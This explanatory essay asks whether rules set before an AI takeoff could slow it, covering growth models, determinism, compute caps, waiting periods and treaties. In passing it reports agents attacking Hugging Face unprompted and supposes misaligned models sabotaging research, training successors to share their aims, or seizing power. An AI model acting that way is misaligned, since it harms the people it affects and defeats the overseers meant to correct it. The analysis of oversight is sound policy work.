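# Whether governance enacted before an AI takeoff shapes how fast the takeoff goes

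## What takeoff speed means and which inputs determine it

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human-level ability to AI with ability far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect a fast takeoff. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI systems to build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

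Much of the planning for advanced AI treats takeoff speed as fixed and focuses on how governments should prepare. Others argue that laws and agreements already in force when takeoff begins could slow it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed slowing research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Whether any such rule could work depends on what determines takeoff speed.

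### Where takeoff starts and ends

Writers measure takeoff between different endpoints. In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every cognitive task. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson measured an earlier period, from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He weighted tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they made it a priority, and "automate" means that there are enough chips to run a copy for every worker replaced. Davidson's period therefore ends about where Bostrom's begins. Davidson guessed that the later period, from AI on a par with human professionals to superintelligence,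 would take less than a year.

He admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. At 5%, one lucky success such as automated driving could mark the start of takeoff, and at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, avoided such thresholds by using world output instead. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

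Christiano's yardstick and Davidson's measure different things. Davidson's full write-up, the *Takeoff speeds report*, distinguishes capability takeoff, the rise in what the best AI systems can do whether or not they are deployed, from impact takeoff, the rise in AI's effect on the economy and society. Either can be faster than the other. If the best systems improve enormously in a year but regulation and caution keep them out of most workplaces, and those barriers then erode over decades, capability takeoff is fast and impact takeoff is slow. Impact takeoff is the faster one if rules hold AI's economic effect near zero until a misaligned system, one pursuing ends its makers did not intend, seizes power by force and the impact arrives all at once.

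Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff, and harder to forecast. The first question about any proposed rule is which of the two it affects. A release rule, which sets a condition a model must meet before its developer offers it to outside users, directly affects impact but may not affect what a company runs in its own data centres at all. A compute cap, which limits the computing power a developer may use for training or research, affects capability.

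### Effective compute and Davidson's three years

Most modellers who forecast capability takeoff use effective compute as their single measure of AI progress. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, weighted by how efficiently the software of the time used it. Raw computing power is counted in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. If 2025 software gets as much out of one FLOP as 2020 software got out of ten, the same chips provide ten times the effective compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures individual improvements the same way, so an algorithm with a gain of 2 reaches the same result with half the compute.

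In Davidson's version, the effective compute of the largest training run is the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. If software quality and spending both double in a year while FLOP per dollar stays flat, effective compute quadruples.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, an analysis that uses a modified version of the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, treats effective compute as something a developer accumulates at a rate set by the chips and software in use now. It does so on the grounds that a better algorithm raises the value only of the compute spent from then on, whereas most models multiply today's software efficiency by all the compute ever spent on training. The difference matters for any rule about chips, because a developer with excellent algorithms and few chips still has to spend the compute before the improvement shows up in a model.

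Davidson's 2023 framework, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is dated, but later models still use its structure, and it is the easiest way to see what determines takeoff speed. He estimated how long a takeoff would last by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the gap in effective compute between training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and training AI that can do all of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, but he found anything from 10 to 100 million plausible and considered the evidence, which came from machine learning and biology, weak.

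He first estimated the speed from human investment alone. In a simple calculation, effective compute grew about threefold a year and crossed the gap in eight years. A fuller simulation, which included more of the practical bottlenecks to spending, took about 12 years. He then let AI do a growing share of the research on software and chips as it crossed the gap. In his best-guess case, this feedback from automation cut the time by more than half, to about five years. When he ran the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, the median was 2.9 years.

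The abstract gives the 10,000-fold gap and the three-year takeoff together, but the two figures come from different exercises. In the simulation with the 10,000-fold gap, takeoff took five years. The three-year figure is the median of a set of simulations whose median gap was nearer 2,000-fold, and which allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. Takeoff took 0.8 years or less in a tenth of those simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. Many of the fastest had a small gap and a lot of room to move more of the world's chips onto one training run, which is a spending decision that people could make differently.

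Some of the numbers are out of date. Davidson put the doubling time for software efficiency at roughly one year, while Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use 4.5 months in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also forecasts different milestones, the full automation of coding and then superintelligence, so its durations are not directly comparable with Davidson's.

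### Three feedback loops

The automation that cut Davidson's estimate from 12 years to five works through more than one feedback loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods used to make the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the chip research now done at firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips are used to train better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which make more chips.

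| Loop | Main delay in each round | Rough odds that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, less for later adjustments | 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | About 5 factors of ten, using energy captured on Earth |

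Forethought calls these numbers very rough, but their pattern is still informative. The loop that is fastest and most likely to be automated first is also the most likely to die out. If it does, the chip loops could still drive a slower acceleration, and they run through factories that inspectors can find.

The delay in each round of improvement usually gets too little attention. In some models of self-improvement, capability becomes infinite at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026), which calls the delay the generation time, proves that when improvement comes in separate rounds, this can happen only if the rounds shrink towards zero length fast enough. If the rounds have a fixed minimum length, growth can still outrun any exponential, but capability remains finite at every date.

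A waiting period, during which a developer may not use a newly trained model to improve future models, would set a legal minimum for the generation time. If training and waiting together take six months, at most six generations fit into three years. The waiting period would limit the number of generations but not how much AI improves in each one.

### The growth law for software

Because the software loop turns fastest, most of the mathematics concerns it. The standard law comes from the economics of innovation. Write S for software efficiency and R for research effort:

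$$\frac{\text{growth of } S \text{ per year}}{S} = \frac{R}{S^{\beta}}$$

The left side of the equation is the relative growth rate, the percentage by which software improves in a year. The right side is research effort divided by a difficulty term, which rises as software gets better because researchers take the easy ideas first. Ord calls this the fishing-out effect. The exponent β (beta) determines how steeply difficulty rises. When software efficiency doubles, the next percentage gain becomes twice as hard if β = 1 and four times as hard if β = 2.

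Takeoff speed then depends on how research effort changes as research gets harder. To illustrate, we can track the growth rate of software efficiency over three doublings, starting from an invented rate of 40% a year.

| Case | At the start | S has doubled | S is 4 times higher | S is 8 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort fixed, β = 1 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Effort doubles whenever S doubles, β = 2 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
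| Effort doubles whenever S doubles, β = 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Effort doubles whenever S doubles, β = 0.5 | 40% | 57% | 80% | 113% |

With a fixed staff of human researchers, software progress fades as ideas get harder to find. When AI does the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run, so research effort grows with software efficiency. Progress still fades if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, and it accelerates only if effort grows faster than that difficulty.

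Doubling the number of researchers usually produces less than twice the effort, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Economists therefore write effort as the number of researchers raised to a power λ (lambda). With research fully automated, progress speeds up when λ is larger than β, that is, when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which a lasting acceleration has to meet one condition for gains in efficiency and another for gains in capability.

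Chan and colleagues put estimates into the simple version, using averages across three subfields of AI research (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01). With these values, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 3.4 and the one after that 2.6. After roughly 17 months, software would be improving ten times as fast as today.

That calculation assumes full automation, no shortage of compute or data, and a constant r. Its weak point is r. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval includes values below 1, where progress fades. The estimates also come from years in which compute grew rapidly alongside research staff, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from added compute, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The λ estimate of 1.40 also looks suspicious, because it would mean that doubling the researchers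 more than doubles the effort. In Ord's account of the law, λ is 1 or below because researchers get in each other's way. Unmeasured growth in compute might explain the high estimate. And r must eventually fall below 1, when software nears physical limits. The figures therefore make acceleration a real possibility but don't establish it.

### The inputs, and which of them a rule could touch

The growth law represents research effort with a single variable. In practice, a developer combines several inputs to produce that effort, and the finished model needs other inputs.

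| Input | What it contributes | What could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Turns better software into a finished model | A compute cap on training runs |
| Experiment compute | Tests ideas for better software | A cap on research compute as a whole, with oversight of data centres |
| Automated research labour | Writes code, proposes experiments and runs them | A waiting period, or safety conditions on AI that works inside the company |
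| Human labour | Does the same work and sets priorities | Immigration and hiring law, at the margin |
| Investment | Pays for chips and staff | Indirectly, any rule that lowers or delays the expected return |
| Revenue from use | Repays investors and justifies the next round | Release rules, liability, slow adoption |

The first three inputs all run on the same chips. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* groups them as R&D compute, the computing power a developer uses for experiments, automated researchers and training rather than to serve customers. Under a cap on single training runs, the developer could still shift chips into experiments, but a cap on R&D compute would limit all three inputs at once. In that analysis, a tenfold cut in R&D compute makes takeoff about six times slower in the median case.

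How much effect such a cap would have depends on whether research labour can substitute for experiments. If a million AI researchers could find better algorithms by reasoning, with few tests, limits on experiment compute would matter little, and the important rule would be one on automated labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as the deciding question. If labour substitutes easily for compute, software progress alone might sustain an explosion. If the two are complements, extra researchers soon have to wait for chips. An explosion would then require new ideas to make further ideas so easy to find that a constant human staff could set one off too, which the paper finds fairly implausible.

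The data do not settle how much algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, which is the most important unknown in the growth law for judging compute caps. Chan and colleagues report that software-only acceleration looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assumed that compute drives algorithmic progress and derived that the length of task AI agents can complete must grow in proportion to compute. But their model rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, so it is not evidence against one, and they call their experimental support limited. The AI Futures model also gives experiment compute nearly all the weight during takeoff, partly because of a poll of AI researchers.

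Revenue from AI products can affect how quickly developers build more capable systems. Investors could in theory increase spending on compute by several orders of magnitude at once, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that they will increase it in steps, funding a larger system and seeing what its products earn before deciding on the next. A rule that delayed a product's release by a year would postpone that decision, so it could slow capability takeoff as well as impact takeoff, though only for developers who need the revenue.

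### Exogenous speed and reactive levers

Economists call a quantity exogenous when it comes from outside the decisions they are studying, and endogenous when those decisions partly set it. A rush-hour traffic jam is exogenous for a commuter choosing when to leave home, who can plan around it but cannot shorten it, and endogenous for a city council choosing whether to charge a toll. Takeoff speed is exogenous for a school board revising its syllabus, but it may be endogenous for a government with leading AI developers on its territory, or for several such governments acting together.

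The forecasts above mostly leave out rules, so they cannot settle whether governance affects takeoff speed. Forethought's odds of acceleration hold "absent human bottlenecks like regulation", and Davidson's model ignores the lag between developing AI and deploying it, along with other delays. A median of three years from such a model assumes that nobody intervenes. The model does show that takeoff speed depends on spending, which people control. It does not show whether a law could change spending decisions and keep them changed while rivals press ahead.

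People who want a longer takeoff value time so much because societies control technology mostly through regulation, liability and public pressure that act after a harm or warning has appeared. Someone has to notice the harm, trace it to an AI system and persuade a legislature, an agency or a court to act. Then the developer has to comply. If all of that takes one year, software advances by one year's worth at today's pace, but by ten years' worth at the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' worked example. In the tenfold case, by the time the rule takes effect, nobody uses the systems it was written for.

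Faster takeoff also gives less warning. The *Takeoff speeds report* by Davidson notes that it leaves less time between clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, with fewer people paying attention. Ord adds that bigger jumps between releases would deny society the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. Reactive governance levers respond to impact, but the danger may come from capability that has had little impact so far, since developers use their newest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic on how much of its research and development AI completes while people supervise only at a high level. The share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. Outsiders would not have known this if Anthropic had not published it.

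Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare their measures beforehand and activate them as evidence arrives, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. They also want governments to use AI to speed up their own procedures, which would shorten the year in the example above. Governments would be under less time pressure if AI became superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or hacking long before it did so in general, which Chan and colleagues consider possible. Governments could then respond to those narrow advances while there was still time.

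## The view that technology and competition set the pace

Preparing rules before takeoff is pointless if no rule can change how fast AI develops. Technological determinists think this is roughly the case. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives determine which technologies appear, and in what order, regardless of what people prefer. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend an especially strong version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded the start-up Mechanize to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

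Determinism about takeoff speed depends on four premises: many actors can build advanced AI, they find the same ideas independently, the rewards for being first grow as the goal gets closer, and regulators can see little of software research.

### The four premises

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that many actors can build powerful AI because the recipe is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from data and computing power. If one company held back, he wrote, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would keep going, and he saw no way to make them stop.

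But many of the actors who could eventually build advanced AI have little influence on its pace today. The newsletter writer Alberto judges in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. Being able to reproduce last year's best model doesn't let a company determine when a better one arrives. As long as other companies stay behind, a few governments could in principle slow progress at the frontier by regulating a few companies.

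Barnett and colleagues cite historical examples of independent discovery. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process still used to smelt the world's aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues argue that the same pattern appears in AI. They infer from NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

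These cases show that a technology rarely depends on one inventor, but not that it would arrive on time if a restriction hit every inventor at once. If inventions follow soon after their prerequisites, delaying a prerequisite should delay the invention, and advanced chips are a prerequisite that governments can restrict. People also don't always pursue an invention once it becomes possible. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

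The premise about growing rewards rests on recursive self-improvement. Amodei worries that a leader whose AI designs the next generation of AI could keep extending its lead, which would make restraint harder. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its rival, a lead that amounts to six months of progress at today's pace. If AI then makes research progress ten times faster, the same six months amount to five years of progress at today's pace, and a one-month pause means giving up ten months of such progress. The leader would therefore give up more by pausing just when the systems are becoming more dangerous.

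This assumes that coming first is worth it. Grace replies that if an AI would probably ruin the people who build it, they have no more economic incentive to build it than any other worthless machine. She allows that developers might misjudge the danger, or care more about a chance of scientific success than about later harms. How hard developers race therefore depends partly on their beliefs about risk, which evidence and argument can change.

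Software progress is also hard to see from outside a company. A better training method may be a few pages of code running on chips the company already owns, so an inspector outside would not notice it. Inspectors inside the company could see more, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.

An early result suggests how precise such monitoring might be. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. An estimate this precise is good enough to detect a large acceleration but not to enforce a tight speed limit. Determinists are right that software is hard to police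 from outside, but their premise is weaker once evaluators work inside the companies.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of why takeoff would gather speed by itself. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of his book, sets out his formula:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here, I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it rises. O is optimisation power, the effort that people and machines put into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, how strongly the system resists improvement. The growth law for software also divides research effort by difficulty.

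Bostrom expects the effort applied to improving AI (O) to rise during takeoff, because human-level AI would attract interest and investment, and later the AI itself would contribute most of the effort. Recursive self-improvement begins at that later point, which he calls the crossover. The difficulty of improving the AI (R) might stay low or fall, since a project could buy far more hardware, let its system read everything people have written, or find one last missing insight. He concludes that a takeoff lasting anywhere from minutes to years is more likely than one lasting decades.

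Bostrom didn't present the formula as a law of nature. In one of his example trajectories, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, and he notes that the assumption of constant recalcitrance would fail before then. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, stresses that Bostrom meant the equations only as illustrations.

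Policy could also change both terms in Bostrom's formula, optimization power (O) and recalcitrance (R). Halving O halves the speed of improvement, and so does doubling R. A limit on spending or computing power would reduce O, and a ban on an efficient method would increase R. Bostrom acknowledged that restrictive regulation might raise recalcitrance for brain emulation, the proposal to scan a brain and run it as software. His argument supports determinism only if we also assume that nobody restrains the rise in O.

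The guide's writer has another reason to doubt the argument for a fast takeoff. The argument assumes, with little support from the chapter, that progress before the crossover will already be explosive or that the crossover lies close to human-level AI. The writer also checked whether a surge of money speeds up a technology. Public funding for renewable energy in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, but the measures of technical progress barely responded. This is weak evidence because it comes from a quick look at some charts. If AI research responds to money as weakly as renewable energy seems to have done, new investment will speed up takeoff less than Bostrom expects, and limits on investment will slow it less than regulators hope.

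### Three meanings of "fixed"

People who call takeoff speed fixed may mean that nobody can change it, that nobody will change it, or that a particular actor should plan as if it were fixed. These claims need different evidence.

Even Barnett and colleagues don't claim that nobody can change the pace. They accept that people may be able to delay a powerful technology or regulate its use, and deny only that humanity can forgo it. That concedes most of what matters to anyone who wants two more years before superintelligence. One of their examples of failure is the US attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. The median takeoff in Davidson's simulations lasted 2.9 years. A rule that took five years to collapse could outlast a takeoff of that length, though this would matter only if the rule slowed AI progress while it was in force. Grace suspects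 that people tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, and so assume that if they can't stall AI forever, they can't stall it at all.

Amodei came closer to the claim in January, when he called even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", with the exception that democracies could deny chips to autocracies for a few years and use some of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. By September he was writing that companies must slow down, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

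He changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. These are reasons to want a slowdown, but they don't make one easier to enforce, so they do little to answer his own January argument about authoritarian states.

The claim that nobody will slow AI is a political forecast, and it has better evidence behind it. After the September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for its plan. President Trump refused, and China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto concluded that the slowdown probably wouldn't happen. By November, Amodei could point to a White House accord that encouraged steps like his embedded evaluators, and to a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Neither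 limits the speed of development, so the forecast has held up so far, but the politics changed a good deal in two months.

A forecast like this can also be partly self-fulfilling, because legislators won't work to pass a law they think is futile. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago rejects total determinism and argues that societies can still choose to develop some technologies before others.

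A developer with little influence over the speed of takeoff can sensibly plan as if it were fixed, even when developers could change it a lot by acting together. Suppose ten equal developers would complete takeoff in three years, and its speed is proportional to their combined effort. If one quits, the other nine need four months longer. If all ten halve their effort, takeoff lasts six years. In practice, one developer quitting could have even less effect, because its staff and customers might move to the other nine.

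The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz combines the two positions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He thinks superintelligence could arrive in 2027, so a good plan cannot assume more time than that, though it should still work if events take longer. He also thinks collective action by companies or governments would lengthen the timeline.

Anyone who could organise joint action, such as a government able to bring the ten developers to an agreement, would be wrong to treat the speed as fixed. Amodei's plan combines steps a company can take alone with steps that need joint action. Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators on its own, but limiting the pace of progress requires other companies and, because some forms of coordination raise legal problems, help from governments. Since laws take time, he wants companies to start setting voluntary standards in the meantime, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic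 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026).

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Much of the impression that rules don't affect takeoff speed comes from forecasts that, like Davidson's, leave rules out. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy, using biological brains as a guide to the computing power required. She did not try to model outside events that might halt normal research. That is reasonable for a baseline, but if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, her forecast would have left out one of the largest influences on the outcome.

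The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) similarly forecasts AI milestones on the assumption that progress is as fast as technically feasible. The update came out late partly because the group had been finishing its own proposals for slowing AI down. The forecasts describe what the group expects if nobody adopts those proposals.

In November Lifland and colleagues moved their dates forward. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define its arrival as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

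Commentators easily drop such conditions, but the probabilities are different without them. Suppose the chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then 45%. Quoting the 60% as a plain prediction assumes that governments and companies will do nothing to slow progress, so citing it as proof that they can't is circular.

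### Rivalry and nuclear restraint

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine have them today, even though rivalry once seemed to rule out such restraint too. Bertrand Russell argued that only a world government could deter nations from building and using these weapons, but there has never been one. Grace counts non-proliferation among the impressive things the world has coordinated on.

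Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite lesson. They regard nuclear weapons as the true test of whether humanity can control technology, because the weapons have no substitute and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to prevent it. Grace considers how far the weapons spread, while Barnett and colleagues consider whether they came to exist at all. But the history does refute the claim that rivals can never restrain themselves when a technology offers a decisive advantage.

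Nuclear restraint gives less support to the claim that rivals could slow an AI takeoff. It mostly limited the use of nuclear weapons and their spread to more countries. It didn't stop the leading powers from racing to build them, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb only four years after the United States. Hiroshima also showed everyone the danger while very few bombs existed, but AI may produce no comparable warning until takeoff is well under way. And a country can benefit from a nuclear weapon without firing it, whereas companies earn money from AI by running it every day, so restraint would cost them more.

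The comparison is more hopeful for physical inputs. Advanced chips come from factories that cost billions of dollars and are about as hard to hide as uranium enrichment plants. Governments could monitor those factories as they do nuclear material, though better software might keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous system needs.

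## The view that rules set in advance can lengthen a takeoff

An AI takeoff needs chips, researchers and money, and governments can restrict at least some of these. If a law reduces one of them and nothing else makes up for it, AI improves more slowly, so the speed of takeoff depends partly on policy. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) argue that a proposal slows AI development only if it cuts an input or makes developers use their inputs less efficiently. For example, developers who gave up models that reason in a form people cannot read might need more computing power to reach the same ability.

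The argument doesn't establish that any particular rule would work. A developer that runs short of one input may substitute another, and a government may drop a rule when a rival gets close. But anyone who proposes a rule should be able to say which input it would reduce and how an outsider could check.

Supporters usually call their aim pacing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as moderating when developers build AI above a given capability, either in one country or worldwide. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, contrasts it with a pause. Under pacing, he writes, a government slows AI when institutions cannot keep up and lets it speed up again when they can. He complains that nobody knows what this would mean in practice. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers could agree to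 a yearly limit on how fast frontier AI improves.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but didn't ask for the slowdown itself. They argued that no company or country dares to slow down alone and that the tools for doing it together don't exist. They want the option to slow down so that there is more time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require pacing today with little setup, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

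### Caps on research compute

Larsen and Dean, who work at the AI Futures Project, want AI companies to regularly disclose how they use their computing power and to let an independent auditor verify the figures. The companies would then move computing power from research that makes AI more capable to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean suggest capping capabilities research at 15%.

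To produce the figures, a company would log who ran each job on its chips, which chips it used and how long it took. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip, and then sort the jobs with a mixture of AI and human reviewers. Capabilities research would include any work that makes AI more capable, even if the work also makes it safer. This covers training runs, experiments on algorithms, preparing training data and the company's own use of AI for any of these. In one illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. After the reallocation, it uses 19% for capabilities research and 51% for serving customers.

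A cap on all research compute avoids the loophole in a cap on training runs alone. It also costs the company less than a shutdown would, because the company can use the chips removed from research to serve paying customers.

However, that money can buy more chips. If a company's computing power quadruples, 15% of the new total equals 60% of the old one, which is nearly what the company in the illustration spent on capabilities research before the cap. A cap set as a share of computing power would therefore have to fall as companies grow. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, mentions a version that would avoid this problem by limiting spending on AI research to 10% of what companies spent on computing power at the end of 2026, or to zero.

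Deciding which jobs count as capabilities research is harder than counting hours. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot make large gains in capability with computing power that it reports as being for something else. This condition is hard to meet because, for instance, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

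In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a way around the problem. A company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. It would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. The auditor would not need to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company gains little from a discovery it must share with its rivals. The government would measure how fast frontier AI was improving and adjust the minimums.

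Audited disclosures would also help enforce rules other than a cap. A company that promised not to use its newest model for research could break the promise on chips it had not reported. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

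### Waiting periods

Amodei's preferred speed limit would restrict automated AI research. He accepts uses that AI companies have relied on for years, such as having models write code that filters data or speed up the arithmetic on their chips, but objects to models building their successors with no human involvement or understanding, which he thinks may soon be possible. To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any significantly more capable model could work on its successors, in a passage that Lifland quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

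Under a rule that bars a developer from using a new model in research for 90 days, the developer would keep its staff, chips and older models, so the effect of the rule depends on how fast new models arrive. If the developer finishes a better model once a year, its researchers can use the newest one for nine months out of twelve. If it finishes a better model every month, they can never use the three newest. A waiting period therefore has little effect when progress is slow and more as progress speeds up, without anyone having to amend the law.

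Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and may extend the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Amodei argues that even a short delay helps because it stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Lifland thinks the postponement slows AI progress less than the 14-day wait would if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, because research continued during the postponement.

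Critics mostly want a longer wait. Common Dreams (2026) reported that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed periods "too fast". Westover suggested six months, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggested nine months, partly for a reason unrelated to speed. A capable but misaligned model might sabotage the research it was working on, or train the next model to share its aims, and a long lag would postpone when any model inside a company could do either.

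To enforce a waiting period, an auditor has to know when it began. The developer could file a fingerprint of each finished model with the auditor. A fingerprint is a short code computed from all the numbers that make up the model, and changing any of those numbers changes the code. The auditor could then compute the codes of the models the research department is using and look up when the developer filed them, without taking a copy of any model.

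But developers adjust their models constantly, and each adjustment produces a new fingerprint. If every new fingerprint restarted the waiting period, a trivial repair would put a model out of use for months. If small changes were exempt, a developer could make enough of them to turn an old model into a far better one without waiting. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, but he assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous.

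### A slowdown agreed between the United States and China

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. In its detailed scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Under Plan A, the two countries keep building data centres but hold back better algorithms, so most of the remaining progress comes from added computing power. This is presumably attractive because inspectors can count data centres, whereas a better algorithm can suddenly multiply the power of every existing chip. Researchers would have to make their ideas fully public.

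In the discussion under the project's announcement, a member of the team at Lightcone, an organisation that helped make the scenario, proposed the reverse. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve at whatever pace the shortage allowed. He thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Another reader objected that publishing ideas would speed up the discovery of an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted severe penalties for sharing such research.

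The project replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy could also make the agreement less stable. If only the two governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, either could run it in secret, and neither could be sure the other wasn't doing so.

In the scenario, the international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had come to think it might be better to start with American rules and build an agreement on them.

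### A halt by treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted for MIRI that would stop the advance of AI altogether, potentially for decades. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the executive council governing the treaty, and they would press all other countries to join.

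The treaty classifies training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It prohibits runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Developers have already trained models above the upper limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations for its R1 model. Existing models could stay in use.

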